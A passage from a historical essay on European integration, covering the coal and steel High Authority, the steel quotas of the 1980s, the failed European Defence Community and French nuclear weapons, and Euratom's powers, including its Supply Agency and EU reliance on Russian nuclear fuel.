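After 1959 the High Authority mostly made recommendations. It wanted a common policy for all forms of energy but had no powers over oil. In 1965, with the ministers' unanimous consent, it authorised national coal subsidies that the treaty forbade. When governments could not agree on a common tariff against cheap steel from outside the Community, the High Authority used its own powers in the winter of 1963 to 1964 to recommend a minimum of 9 per cent, the rate Italy had asked for. The French government complained about the supranational method (CVCE, *The ECSC in difficulties*, 1997).

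By 1966 the High Authority was unwilling to make even the decisions that were clearly within its powers. France had just ended a six-month boycott of the Council of the European Economic Community (EEC), which the Six had founded in 1958 to create a common market in all goods. Kaiser writes that the High Authority tolerated a plainly illegal steel cartel that year because it did not dare to use its powers in the political climate after the boycott.

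On 1 July 1967 a treaty merging the executives of the three Communities came into force. A single Commission replaced the High Authority, and a single Council replaced the three councils of ministers. The coal and steel treaty remained in force, so the new Commission inherited the High Authority's powers over these two industries but had weaker powers over the rest of the economy.

### Compulsory steel quotas, 1980 to 1988

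Demand for steel collapsed after the oil shock of 1973, just as new steelworks in Europe and the developing world were coming into use. In the first year of the crisis, steel prices inside the Community fell 40 per cent. A steelworks has high fixed costs whether or not it runs, so each firm kept producing, which drove prices down further.

The Commission began by monitoring the market and recommending prices. From 1977 Étienne Davignon, the Belgian commissioner for industry, added minimum prices, protection against imports, voluntary production targets, and aid in return for closing capacity. He negotiated through Eurofer, an association that the big steel companies had formed in 1976. Small mills around Brescia in Italy, which melted scrap in electric furnaces and could still make a profit, ignored the restrictions, and so did some French and German firms. The Commission fined about twenty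 firms in 1978 and 1979 for breaking the price rules.

A new price war broke out in 1980, and the Commission asked the Council to accept that there was a manifest crisis. Only West Germany opposed compulsory quotas. It gave way in return for rules to phase out state aid, which its firms' competitors in France, Italy and Belgium were receiving. Tanaka dates the declaration to October 1980 and the end of the quotas to June 1988. Alter and Steinberg put the vote in 1981, the year the governments agreed on the state aid rules and extended the quotas.

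The Commission set each firm's quota every quarter by reducing its past output by a percentage. If a mill had a reference output of 100,000 tonnes and the reduction was 20 per cent, it could make 80,000. If it made 90,000, it normally paid a fine of 75 European currency units for each extra tonne, or 750,000 in all. Klöckner, a large German company that wanted to run its modern Bremen works at full capacity, repeatedly exceeded its quotas and went to the Court. The Court rejected its main challenge in 1982, so the firm remained bound by quotas that the German government had agreed to.

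Alter and Steinberg offer four reasons why the Council agreed this time. Everyone now accepted that Europe's excess steel capacity was permanent. Governments had spent years on costly national rescues and were glad to let Brussels take the blame for closures. The Commission was already negotiating for all of them in a world trade dispute over steel. Finally, Alter and Steinberg suggest that ministers gave up power more easily because the treaty would expire in 2002. This last reason is the least convincing, since 2002 was more than twenty years away and few of the ministers would still be in office. The trade dispute probably counted for more. In 1959 governments could keep American coal out on their own, whereas steel exporters in 1980 faced American complaints against the Community as a whole.

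Compliance was poor at first. Governments kept rescuing their own firms, and France nationalised its steel industry while the new rules on aid were coming in. According to the economist Kent Jones, whom Alter and Steinberg cite, firms stopped cheating on prices only when higher raw material costs made them want to charge the official price. But the Community closed many of its large integrated steelworks in these years, and governments presented the aid as the last of its kind.

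The method resembled that of the 1926 steel cartel. Eurofer shared out quotas among its members, the Commission imposed them, and firms paid fines for exceeding them. Tanaka argues that West German steelmakers had wanted something like this from the start. In 1950 their association was content to have a High Authority if it left firms free in normal times and organised a common cartel in a crisis. On this view the treaty survived as a useful instrument for the industry. The argument fits the industry's association better than it fits Klöckner or the West German government, which wanted no compulsory quotas.

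### Which powers bound a large state

The High Authority and the Court were most successful against open discrimination by nationality, which foreign buyers could recognise and had a reason to complain about. The clearest case against a large state concerned a miners' bonus that the West German government introduced in 1956, which lowered the mines' wage costs. The Dutch mines objected, and the Court ruled in 1961 that the bonus was illegal, but the High Authority had to press the government for another three years before it repealed the bonus. Italy's refusal to publish its road haulage rates helped Italian steel firms, and German steel producers spent five years in litigation over it.

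France kept controlling domestic steel prices throughout the 1950s, in violation of the treaty. It also gave its steel firms cheap state-backed loans, while West Germany gave its firms tax credits. Neither the loans nor the tax credits explicitly discriminated by nationality. National credit, tax and exchange-rate policies distorted the market more than any tariff, but the High Authority had little control over them.

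Alter and Steinberg remark that the High Authority was the only body the Court really held to the rules. The miners' bonus shows that this is a little unfair, but the Court did rule against the High Authority on Monnet's margin and, in Meroni, on the scrap scheme. Firms and governments brought 226 coal and steel cases between 1953 and 1963. The average then fell from about 31 cases a year to between five and six, perhaps because the High Authority was by then making few decisions worth contesting.

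Their study compares the treaty's terms with what governments and firms did during four periods, each with a crisis in which the Council could have used the treaty's emergency powers. It relies mainly on earlier histories, along with interviews with officials in Brussels in 2004. It concludes that the Community was mostly a "paper tiger", which governments used when enough of them wanted a common response and otherwise ignored. This describes the Council's powers well, but it fits the ban on double pricing less well, since French buyers had been asking for the ban since 1949 and the German government never got double pricing back.

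The High Authority never reduced the output of French or German heavy industry against the will of the government concerned. The limits on German steel had ended with the occupation, and in 1957 West Germany, including the Saar, made 28 million tonnes, two and a half times its last Allied ceiling. Morrison had hoped in 1951 that the investment rules would hold German steel output back, but they did not.

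### Homes, retraining and the end of the treaty

The High Authority had an easier time spending its levy money, since no government objected to help for its own miners. It is usually credited with financing about 112,500 homes for workers in its first fifteen years, at about $1,770 each. Many miners had been living in very poor conditions, and the loans let some of them buy a home for the first time. The Community and the governments also shared the cost of moving redundant workers into new jobs. The Community's regional aid and retraining came to about $150 million and helped create around 100,000 jobs, about a third of which went to people who had lost work in coal or steel.

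These figures do not show how many of the homes and jobs governments would have paid for anyway. Even so, it was unusual in the 1950s for an international body to pay allowances to redundant miners, and the payments made closures easier in districts that had good reason to resist them. Spending on research was less impressive. According to Kaiser, the High Authority for years divided the money roughly in proportion among national projects.

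When steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked for another round of intervention. The governments refused, because most now preferred to leave the industry to the market and were tired of paying for it. The Commission had already announced in March 1991 that it would let the treaty expire on schedule, and it had stopped lending to the industry by 1994. The treaty ended on 23 July 2002. The remaining assets, about 1.6 billion euros, went into a fund that still pays for coal and steel research.

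The institutions have lasted much longer than the policies. From 1958 the Assembly and the Court served all three Communities, and the Assembly later became the European Parliament. The drafters of the EEC treaty used the coal and steel treaty as a model, and Alter and Steinberg point especially to the procedure that lets a national court refer a question to the European Court. Under the coal and steel treaty, national courts could ask only whether a Community decision was valid. The EEC treaty also let them ask what the treaty meant, and the judges later built much of European law on that procedure.

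Governments were less willing to copy the High Authority's powers. The new Commission could take a state to court for breaking the EEC treaty, but it could not withhold the state's money as the High Authority could. Alter and Steinberg think the pool's failures may have made governments less afraid of further integration by showing that ministers could control the executive. This is plausible but hard to test, because the same governments already had weaker institutions in mind for the EEC before the 1959 vote.

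In March 1954 Pierre Ricard, speaking for the French steelmakers at a meeting with German industrialists in Paris, called the Community's results very bad for French steel. He complained that Monnet would not work with the industry and that social charges still differed between countries. Tanaka found a letter that Hans-Günther Sohl, the head of August Thyssen-Hütte, sent to Adenauer a few days later, arguing that these differences proved the need for economic integration beyond coal and steel. Sohl wanted this wider integration even though he thought the High Authority should do little more than supervise and mediate. Four years later Haas described this kind of pressure as spillover.

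## The failed European army and the nuclear weapons question, 1950 to 1958

The first attempt to extend the pool began in October 1950, before the Six had signed the coal and steel treaty, because the United States wanted German soldiers, not because of the economic pressures that Haas described. René Pleven, the French prime minister, responded by proposing a European army in which Germans could serve without West Germany having an army of its own. In *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army*, Pleven (1950) told the National Assembly that his government had hoped to let people get used to a European community before the community took on defence, but that world events had left the government no option.

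Pleven also told the deputies that the coal and steel plan would guarantee that western Europe's heavy industries "cannot be used for aggressive purposes". The treaty that the Six signed the following April gave no such guarantee, because it did not cover arms factories. The army plan was the first of the French proposals to deal with weapons directly.

### The European Defence Community

Pleven wanted to mix the nationalities "at the level of the smallest possible unit", so that a few hundred Germans might serve beside French and Italian troops in the same division. A European defence minister would have the powers of a national one and would follow directives from a council of ministers. There would be a common budget and arms programme. Countries that already had armies would keep control of any forces they did not contribute. West Germany had no army, so all its soldiers would belong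 to the European one. Pleven thought that German divisions under a German defence ministry would sooner or later bring back a national army and German militarism.

Allied officers doubted that a division of small units speaking different languages could fight, and Adenauer would not accept terms that applied only to Germans. Both objections had changed the plan a good deal by 27 May 1952, when the Six signed a treaty in Paris to set up the European Defence Community (EDC). Britain again stayed out.

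The U.S. Senate's *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952), an unofficial English translation, shows how closely the drafters followed the coal and steel treaty. The executive, the Commissariat, was modelled on the High Authority and was to have nine members, with no more than two from any one country. It would decide by a majority of those present, with at least four members in favour. The treaty also provided for a Council of Ministers, an Assembly and a Court, and was to last fifty years. Article 38 provided for a later federal or confederal Europe that would take over these institutions. Italian negotiators had promoted this idea, according to the UEF, a federalist association.

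No member could recruit or keep its own armed forces in Europe, except for troops and ships for overseas territories, contingents for Berlin, Austria and United Nations missions, the police, and a bodyguard for the head of state. In wartime, NATO's supreme commander would direct the European army.

By 1952 the smallest national unit had grown to a *groupement* of about 13,000 men in peacetime and up to 15,600 in war, in effect a small division. Nationalities would mix only in the army corps above it, although everyone would wear the same uniform. A government that wanted its soldiers back would therefore have found them in complete formations with their own tanks and guns. It could also ask for them legally if it faced disturbances at home, because Article 12 required the Commissariat to release as many of that member's troops as the situation required. The Commissariat had only to inform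 the Council. But a breakaway army would have lost its corps staffs and common supplies, and would have had to replace many of its senior officers. These losses would have been a much greater obstacle to war than the coal and steel treaty had created, but they would not have made war impossible.

### Licences for weapons

Article 107 of the EDC treaty prohibited anyone in the Community from making, importing or exporting war materials without a licence from the Commissariat. The licence requirement also covered prototypes, technical research and the building of arms plants. War materials included machine guns, tanks, warships, military aircraft, atomic, biological and chemical weapons, and machines that could only be used to make arms. The Commissariat's agents could question firms directly and check their answers. The Court could fine unlicensed producers up to fifty times the value of the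 goods.

The licensing rules were stricter for "strategically exposed areas", where the Commissariat needed the Council's unanimous consent to license production of a second list of weapons. The treaty formally ruled out discrimination and named no country here, but the negotiators meant West Germany, which bordered the Soviet bloc. Any of the other five member states could therefore have blocked a German atomic bomb for fifty years.

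France would have needed only an ordinary licence, but at most two of the nine members of the Commissariat, which issued licences, could be French. The Commissariat had to license research unless it saw a danger to the Community's internal security, and it had to license arms for national forces overseas, up to what those forces needed. A French government would have found it hard to argue that its colonial troops needed an atomic bomb. By most accounts, the treaty's definitions also treated the production of more than 500 grams of plutonium a year as weapons work. A bomb required several kilograms, but any serious French reactor programme would also have produced that much, and France had just adopted a five-year plan to build reactors.

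### The French vote of August 1954

French governments put off a vote on the European army treaty for more than two years because they could not find a majority for it. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty, while Italy waited for France. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate and defeated the treaty. The same Assembly had passed the coal and steel treaty by a wide margin in December 1951.

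In the 1951 coal and steel treaty, France had traded its already failing controls over Germany for a permanent say in German industry. In 1954, when it was considering the EDC, France had a working army and West Germany had none, so equal treatment meant that West Germany would gain soldiers while France gave up command of its own. The exception for overseas territories would also have divided the French army into European and colonial parts. Many deputies feared that Germans would dominate the European part while French officers were fighting in Asia and Africa. Britain had promised to cooperate with the EDC but would not join it, which left France without a partner strong enough to balance West Germany.

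The treaty had also lost its urgency. Stalin had died in March 1953, the fighting in Korea had stopped that July, and France had ended its war in Indochina in July 1954. The Communists, who cast nearly a third of the votes against the treaty, opposed any German rearmament. The Gaullists objected to any supranational army. About half the Socialists voted against their party's line.

Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister, had gone to Brussels earlier in August to ask the other five to suspend the Commissariat's supranational powers for eight years. They refused, and he put the treaty to the Assembly without recommending it. The Americans had pushed hard for ratification. John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor, had threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy in Europe if France did not ratify. Skogmar (1999) judges in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*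 that the pressure backfired.

Skogmar also lists nuclear weapons among the reasons for the defeat, because influential people in France read the treaty as ruling out a French bomb. This probably mattered more to officials and soldiers than to the Assembly as a whole, since the Communists did not want a French bomb. Still, only four months after the vote, at the end of 1954, Mendès France's government allowed secret studies for a nuclear weapon and a nuclear submarine.

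### German rearmament without a pooled army

Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, put together a replacement within weeks. Under agreements signed in Paris on 23 October 1954, the three Western powers would end the occupation and West Germany would join NATO with an army of its own. West Germany and Italy would also join the Brussels Treaty, a defence pact that Britain, France and the Benelux countries had made in 1948, which then became the Western European Union (WEU). Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent, a commitment it had refused to make to the EDC.

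The French Assembly accepted this by 287 to 260 on 30 December, and the upper house followed on 28 March 1955. West Germany entered NATO on 9 May 1955, five years to the day after Schuman's announcement. Four months after rejecting a treaty meant to prevent a German national army, French deputies had accepted a German army and defence ministry, as Pleven had warned against. In return, France kept its own army, its arms industry and its freedom to build a bomb, and British troops stayed on the Rhine. The majority seems to have valued these more than supranational control over the Germans.

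Adenauer made the new arrangement easier to accept by declaring that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The declaration did not cover research, or weapons that Germany might own or help to make in another country. Skogmar notes that it was also subject to *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine in international law that an obligation can lapse if circumstances change fundamentally, and that the WEU treaty was valid only until 1998. Adenauer later wrote that Dulles had told him at the conference that the doctrine applied.

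The WEU had an Agency for the Control of Armaments to check that members kept to the agreed limits. It could examine statistics and budgets and visit factories and depots, but only on the mainland of Europe, which exempted arms plants in Britain. It had no authority over civilian goods, and NATO officers inspected the forces under NATO command. To enter private factories without the owners' consent, the Agency needed a further convention protecting the firms' legal rights. The seven governments signed one in December 1957, but France never ratified it, so the Agency could visit private plants only by agreement.

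On paper, the WEU also had some control over France's atomic weapons. Once France began producing them in earnest, the WEU Council could decide by majority vote how many France could keep on the continent. The Council never did so, and the Agency never inspected atomic weapons in any country. Skogmar calls the WEU a loose structure for keeping German rearmament within limits, with no supranational features.

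### Atomic energy and the French bomb

After the defeat, Monnet looked for a project that did not involve armies. By February 1955 he favoured a new community for atomic energy that would be limited to peaceful uses and treat all its members equally. He thought it would be easier to agree on because nobody had vested interests in such a new field. O'Driscoll (2002), in *The origins and early history of Euratom, 1955-1968*, calls this lack of vested interests a myth, and French policy in the same months supports O'Driscoll's view.

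France already had an Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), whose reactors would turn natural uranium into plutonium. For submarines and hydrogen bombs, France also wanted enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. The same kind of plant can make slightly enriched uranium for reactor fuel and highly enriched uranium for bombs. Enrichment was extremely expensive, and in 1956 American enrichment plants used about 12 per cent of the electricity produced in the United States.

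The CEA asked Britain to help it build an enrichment plant, but in February 1955 the British had to refuse because the Americans objected. *Missing the nuclear boat* (1998), an article on British policy, concludes that Britain's loyalty to its American agreements ended up encouraging the French military programme. The secret studies had already begun, so the refusal cannot have started the programme, but it did leave France looking for partners on the continent. In March 1955 the French defence committee rejected a European nuclear force but told the foreign minister to seek a European atomic organisation, because France could not afford a complete civil and military programme alone. Deschamps's *Euratom and France's military plans* explains that if the Six shared the cost of civil reactors and an enrichment plant, France could spend more of its own money on weapons.

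The foreign ministers of the Six met at Messina in Sicily in June 1955 and agreed to study an atomic community and a common market for all goods side by side. France wanted the atomic community, while West Germany and the Benelux countries were keener on the common market. Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, chaired the committee that worked out the details in Brussels. Britain took part until it withdrew in November.

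Adenauer had agreed to atomic cooperation with France in April 1955 without consulting German industry. Skogmar says Adenauer knew that France was preparing to make weapons and backed the project for political reasons. German firms wanted to buy reactors and fuel from the Americans and the British, whose technology was far ahead. Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic energy, told officials in Washington that without Britain, Euratom would consist of five blind men and one half-blind one, meaning France. In private he also admitted wanting to keep the weapons option open for Germany. A supranational body with tight control of nuclear fuel would have made that difficult.

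### Monnet's committee and the Assembly's answer

Monnet concluded from the EDC vote that an agreement between governments was not enough. After leaving the High Authority in June 1955, he set up the Action Committee for the United States of Europe, whose members were party and trade union leaders from the six countries. It included the German Social Democrats, who had opposed the coal and steel treaty four years earlier. They joined partly to keep both West Germany and France from having their own nuclear weapons.

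Until January 1956 the Brussels experts had avoided the military question. On 18 January the committee called for a community that would own all nuclear fuel, have a monopoly on buying it and work only for peaceful purposes. No member government could have made a bomb under this plan, because it would never have owned the fuel. The plan went further than the coal and steel treaty, which had left the mines with their existing owners.

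West Germany could not make atomic weapons at home, so for the community to be one of equals, France had either to give them up too or to let the other members make them. French opinion accepted neither. As a compromise, Spaak proposed in the spring of 1956 that members test no bomb for five years, after which Euratom would vote on whether they could resume making weapons. Deschamps dates the offer to May 1955, but Spaak's committee did not yet exist then, and Skogmar's date of spring 1956 fits better. French nationalists had already attacked Spaak in the press, and French officials read the offer as narrowly as they could. Five years from the signing of the Euratom treaty would have run to March 1962, but France exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

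In July 1956 the French Assembly held one of the parliamentary debates that Monnet's committee had asked for. Guy Mollet, the prime minister, led the Socialist party, which belonged to the committee, but he still had to assure the deputies that Euratom would not stop France from making atomic weapons. On that basis they voted 332 to 181 in favour of continuing the negotiations. Skogmar calls the debate a defeat for Monnet's model.

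The Germans had their own objection to a French exemption. When the six foreign ministers met in Venice in late May, Germany had asked for the same inspections at military sites as at civil ones. This was partly a matter of principle, but the Germans also worried that if France could close a plant to inspectors by calling it military, French experts might study German technology through Euratom while hiding their own.

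American policy both helped and hindered European nuclear integration. Dulles told President Eisenhower that an integrated institution with powers of inspection would make it easier to control military uses of nuclear energy by the Six and would tie Germany more firmly to the West. After the EDC failed, he wanted American officials to press for this discreetly. But Washington was also offering enriched uranium for reactors at less than half the estimated price of uranium from a European plant, according to CVCE's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*. The offer suited the Germans, who wanted fuel. It did little for French weapons because, as Deschamps points out, the American uranium would not be enriched enough. It also made the other five less willing to pay for the plant that France most wanted from Euratom.

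### Suez and the exemption

In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. American financial pressure forced them to stop on 6 November, while Adenauer was in Paris with Mollet. The canal was blocked and western Europe ran short of oil, which made atomic power look more urgent. CVCE's *The failure of Euratom* credits the shortage with making France more open to the common market and Germany more open to Euratom. Deschamps writes that the humiliation of Suez also convinced the French that they needed nuclear weapons as soon as possible. They would accept a purely civilian Euratom only if the whole world disarmed.

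Adenauer wanted the common market, so in January 1957 he conceded that Euratom would not supervise fissile material in plants serving a member's defence. The Six signed the Euratom treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, together with the treaty for the European Economic Community. Euratom's inspectors would check civil material in all six countries but would not enter military installations, which in practice were French.

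| Agreement | West Germany and atomic weapons | France and atomic weapons |
|---|---|---|
| EDC treaty, 1952 (never in force) | A licence, with the consent of all six ministers | A licence from the Commissariat |
| Paris agreements, 1954 | A promise not to make them on its territory | Free to make them; the WEU could limit the stocks but never did |
| Euratom treaty, 1957 | The promise stands, with civil material under inspection | Free to make them, with defence plants exempt |

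The controls on France loosened at each step, while West Germany stayed under some restriction throughout. Skogmar concludes that in the long run Euratom did more to keep West Germany without nuclear weapons than to integrate an industry. The Ruhr Authority had also bound only Germany, and Adenauer had spent years getting rid of it. He probably tolerated the unequal terms of 1957 because they came with a common market and because he had offered the restriction himself.

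### The secret talks with Italy and West Germany

Strauss, defence minister since October 1956, was already exploring the gap in Adenauer's promise. In January 1957 he toured French research sites, including the rocket range at Colomb-Béchar in the Algerian desert. He and his French counterpart, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, agreed on joint arms research, set up a committee of at most fifteen officers and technicians, and promised to keep NATO informed. The American embassy's file on the agreement is in *Letter from Max Isenbergh, Special Assistant for Atomic Energy, to Robert Schaetzel* (Isenbergh, 1957).

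In February the British Foreign Office told the Americans it was worried that in ten years the Germans might have weapons from joint research that got round the WEU ban. The American embassy in Paris answered that it had no sign of the French helping Germany to make atomic weapons. On the same day, however, according to Isenbergh's papers, the embassy reported that the French defence minister had said that nothing stopped the two countries from making restricted items in France, testing them together in Algeria and storing them in both countries. He added that the programme did not cover atomic materials.

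In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Europeans began to doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. In November the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, Franz Josef Strauss and Paolo Emilio Taviani, signed a secret protocol on joint work on advanced weapons, including nuclear ones. Historians working from the archives report a further agreement in April 1958 to finance an enrichment plant in France, with France and West Germany each paying 45 per cent and Italy 10 per cent.

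France had thus found partners for the plant that it could not get through Euratom. The arrangement would have stayed within the letter of the 1954 declaration, since nobody would have made a weapon on German soil. It is less clear what the Germans and Italians would have received for their money, because the ministers put little on paper about who would own the weapons or decide to use them. *'Les Anglo-Saxons', F-I-G and the rival conceptions of 'advanced' armaments research* (1998) describes tensions among the three over how to organise the research and how far to involve Britain and the United States.

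Charles de Gaulle returned to power on 1 June 1958 and stopped the nuclear part of the talks within weeks. He wanted France to have its own bomb and did not intend to share the plant, or any decision about the weapons, with West Germany. *European Strategists and European Identity* (Heuser, 1995) traces the later proposals for a European nuclear force and finds that even its supporters could not settle who would control it. They concluded that Europe would need a political union first, and the Six had lost their best chance of one when the EDC failed.

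The three countries went on discussing conventional arms, and France built the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in the Rhône valley with its own money. About ten years later, when France was considering whether to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Francis Perrin, the CEA's high commissioner, advised the government to affirm what he called its "constant policy since 1958". According to the Wilson Center's summary of his advice, France would not give atomic weapons to countries that lacked them or help those countries make them.

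## Euratom's powers and what became of them, 1958 to 2026

The Euratom treaty came into force on 1 January 1958. Its purpose was mainly economic. Article 1 gave the Community the task of creating "the conditions necessary for the speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries", and peace appears only in the preamble. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) differs little from the original on the powers described here.

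Euratom had its own Commission of five members until the merger of 1967. On paper it had several powers that the High Authority lacked, such as owning fissile material and controlling every purchase of nuclear fuel, but it had less control over money and investment. Governments paid for it through fixed contributions rather than through a levy like the one on coal and steel. A firm that planned a reactor or a fuel plant had to notify the Commission, which could discuss the plan and send its views to the government concerned. The Commission could not stop the firm from borrowing, a power the High Authority had in some cases.

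### Reactors and joint research

On 16 November 1956, ten days after the ceasefire at Suez, the six foreign ministers asked three experts how much atomic energy the Six could soon produce. They were Louis Armand, who had run the French railways, Franz Etzel, a German vice-president of the High Authority, and Francesco Giordani, an Italian chemist. *A Target For Euratom* (Armand, Etzel and Giordani, 1957) proposed 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967, to stop Europe's fuel imports from growing. Armand told the press that atomic energy could give Europe back its independence.

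The Six had built about 2 million kilowatts by the end of 1967, less than a seventh of the target. The three experts had assumed that imported fuel would stay scarce and expensive. Within a year oil and American coal were becoming cheaper. This caused the coal crisis of 1958 and 1959 and removed the reason for building reactors quickly. Electricity companies did not want to pay more for nuclear power, and Euratom could not make them.

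In November 1958 the United States signed an agreement with Euratom to share the risk of building about a million kilowatts of American-designed reactors, most of which were to be running by the end of 1963. The United States would lend up to $135 million, sell enriched uranium on easy terms and share the cost of research on the reactors. The programme produced only three plants, Garigliano in Italy, Gundremmingen in Bavaria, and Chooz in France, which French and Belgian companies built together. The three had a combined capacity of about 650,000 kilowatts, and none was supplying electricity by the end of 1963.

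The programme also strained relations inside Euratom. The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, had chosen natural uranium for its reactors so that France would not need American fuel. American-type reactors used slightly enriched uranium, which at the time only the United States could sell in quantity. Euratom was thus helping American manufacturers compete with the strongest national programme among its members. The American design eventually prevailed, even in France, which switched to it in 1969. After the oil shock of 1973, France built more than 50 million kilowatts of American-type reactors in under twenty years, as a national programme run through a state electricity company.

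Euratom tried to develop its own reactor, called Orgel, at its research centre at Ispra in northern Italy. Orgel was meant to run on natural uranium, with heavy water to slow the neutrons and an oil-like organic liquid to carry away the heat. The liquid boils at a much higher temperature than water, so the pipes did not have to withstand great pressure, and it hardly corrodes metal. However, heat and radiation slowly break it down. Euratom built a large test reactor for the project, ESSOR, which started up in 1967. By then no government or electricity company wanted to order such a power station, and Euratom dropped Orgel at the end of the decade.

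Orgel might have failed on technical grounds anyway, but Euratom's research had two built-in problems, a small budget and the Article 7 requirement that all governments agree on each programme. The first five-year programme had 215 million units of account, each worth one dollar, according to CORDIS's *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, an entry in the EU's research database. The CEA alone spent far more in the same years. Governments with large national programmes wanted Euratom to pay for their own laboratories, and each government compared what it paid in with the contracts it got back.

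Étienne Hirsch, Monnet's former colleague, became president of the Euratom Commission in 1959 and tried to defend its independence. De Gaulle refused to reappoint him when his term ended three years later. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, a business history paper, dates Euratom's political and economic crisis to 1965 and a period of stagnation to 1967–69. After that, Euratom gave up the idea of a Community commercial reactor and concentrated on research such as fusion.

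Governments found it easier to share fusion research, because the machines are very expensive and no company expected to sell one soon. Euratom's members built the Joint European Torus at Culham in England, which ran from 1983 to 2023, and Euratom is now one of the seven members of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the 2021-2025 Euratom research and training programme* (2025) puts the programme's budget at nearly 1.4 billion euros for fusion, nuclear safety and radiation protection.

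Euratom had even less success in collecting knowledge that belonged to others. It could license its own patents to any member state or firm that could make good use of them, but the Commission first had to seek an "amicable agreement" for inventions owned by firms. It could see patent applications on nuclear subjects, but an applicant who objected could delay this for up to 18 months, and governments could ask for secrecy on defence grounds. Euratom was therefore unlikely to get a firm to share a valuable process with the other members.

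Euratom's radiation rules have lasted much longer and caused less controversy. The Council set the first common limits on workers' exposure in 1959 and has updated them since. Every government needed such limits, and none lost a reactor contract by adopting them.

### The Supply Agency and the French refusal

The treaty's rules on fuel came closest to a real pool. Article 52 set up an agency, now called the Euratom Supply Agency, with the right to buy any ore or nuclear fuel produced in the Community before anyone else (a right of option) and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. The agency could not favour one user over another because of what the fuel was for.

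The drafters imagined the Agency as something like a clearing house. Electricity companies and laboratories would tell it how much material they wanted, of what kind and at what price, and producers would tell it what they had to sell. The Agency would publish the offers, collect orders and match them. If supply fell short, it would divide the material in proportion to the orders (Article 60). For example, if three companies ordered 100, 200 and 300 tonnes from an offer of 300, they would get 50, 100 and 150. The High Authority could allocate coal only in a declared shortage, but this procedure was supposed to govern every purchase.

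Euratom's supply system was designed for scarcity, but uranium was plentiful in the 1960s. Buyers found their own sellers, and the Agency adapted. Under its simplified procedure, a company negotiates a contract and sends it to the Agency, which becomes a party by signing. The contract is not valid without that signature. The Agency thus came to approve contracts, and it seldom used its power to refuse them.

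This was still too much for France, which had most of the Six's uranium mines and a weapons programme to supply. Article 76 gave it an opening. Seven years after the treaty came into force, the Council was to confirm the supply rules or adopt new ones, but the period ended on 31 December 1964 and it had done neither. At a meeting that November, the Commission had proposed amendments and the French government had questioned whether the old rules would survive the deadline. In November 1965 the French government told French firms that the rules no longer applied. The CEA stopped informing the Agency of its imports and other deals.

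The Commission did not sue until 1971. In *Case 7/71*, the European Court of Justice had to decide whether rules had lapsed because the Council missed the deadline for replacing them. The Court ruled in December 1971 that they had not. It reasoned that the member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it, so they could take those powers back only under an express provision of the treaty.

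EU lawyers still cite the ruling because it stops a government from recovering a power by blocking the decision that would renew it. But France had ignored the rules for six years without penalty, and the Court could only declare that it had broken them. The Council never replaced the supply rules, so they stayed in force, while the Agency went on approving contracts that others had negotiated.

The Agency began to use its power of refusal in the 1990s, when cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union flooded the market. It tried to limit the share of uranium that each company bought from there. A German electricity company that wanted to buy more went to court, losing in 1997 and again on appeal in 1999. The judges accepted that the Agency could refuse a contract to avoid dependence on one region, even if the price was good.

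### Russian fuel

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised a more serious version of the same problem. Factories turn uranium ore into a gas (conversion), enrich it and make it into fuel rods for reactors, and Russia was a large supplier at each stage. Five EU countries (Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia) also run Soviet-designed reactors, and for years only Russia supplied fuel rods for them.

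The table shows Russia's part in deliveries to EU electricity companies. All the figures come originally from the Supply Agency. The 2023 and 2024 figures for uranium and conversion are from a vaee newsletter, *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*, and the 2023 enrichment share is from Nuclear Engineering International. The 2025 uranium tonnage is from World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*, and the 2024 and 2025 enrichment figures are from S&P Global. The 2025 change in conversion is from The Northern Miner's *Europe's Russian uranium reliance grows, Sprott says*, which quotes Sprott, an investment firm that sells uranium funds.

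| From Russia | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 3,419 tonnes (23.5%) | 2,185 tonnes (15.6%) | 2,346 tonnes |
| Conversion | 25.5% | 22.4% | Volume up 9% |
| Enrichment | 38% | 23.6% | 22.6% (volume up 12%) |

Russia's share of enrichment was 30 per cent in 2022 and rose in 2023, the first full year of the war. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Russian deliveries to operators of Western-type reactors did not change that year, so the increase went to operators of Soviet-designed ones. They were probably building up stocks while they looked for another fuel supplier. Russian tonnages fell in 2024 but rose again in 2025, when Russia's share of enrichment fell only because deliveries from European plants rose even more.

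The Agency has mostly published figures and urged companies to diversify. It could do much more, because no new contract with a Russian supplier is valid without its signature. Metalnomist (2025), a trade news site, reported that the Commission planned to stop the Agency from signing such contracts, while letting existing ones run, including one for the Finnish reactors at Loviisa that could last until 2030. Even a ban on new contracts would therefore take years to have its full effect. The law the Commission proposed in June 2025 covered only gas and oil, and left nuclear fuel for later.

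A power that France refused to recognise in the 1960s is now useful to most members. The original rules would have made members share their uranium with one another, and France, which had the most, objected. Today the Agency can instead limit purchases from Russia, on which most members want to depend less. The governments whose reactors need Russian fuel have more reason to object, and the Agency has let them keep buying it.

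### Why Community ownership is nearly nominal

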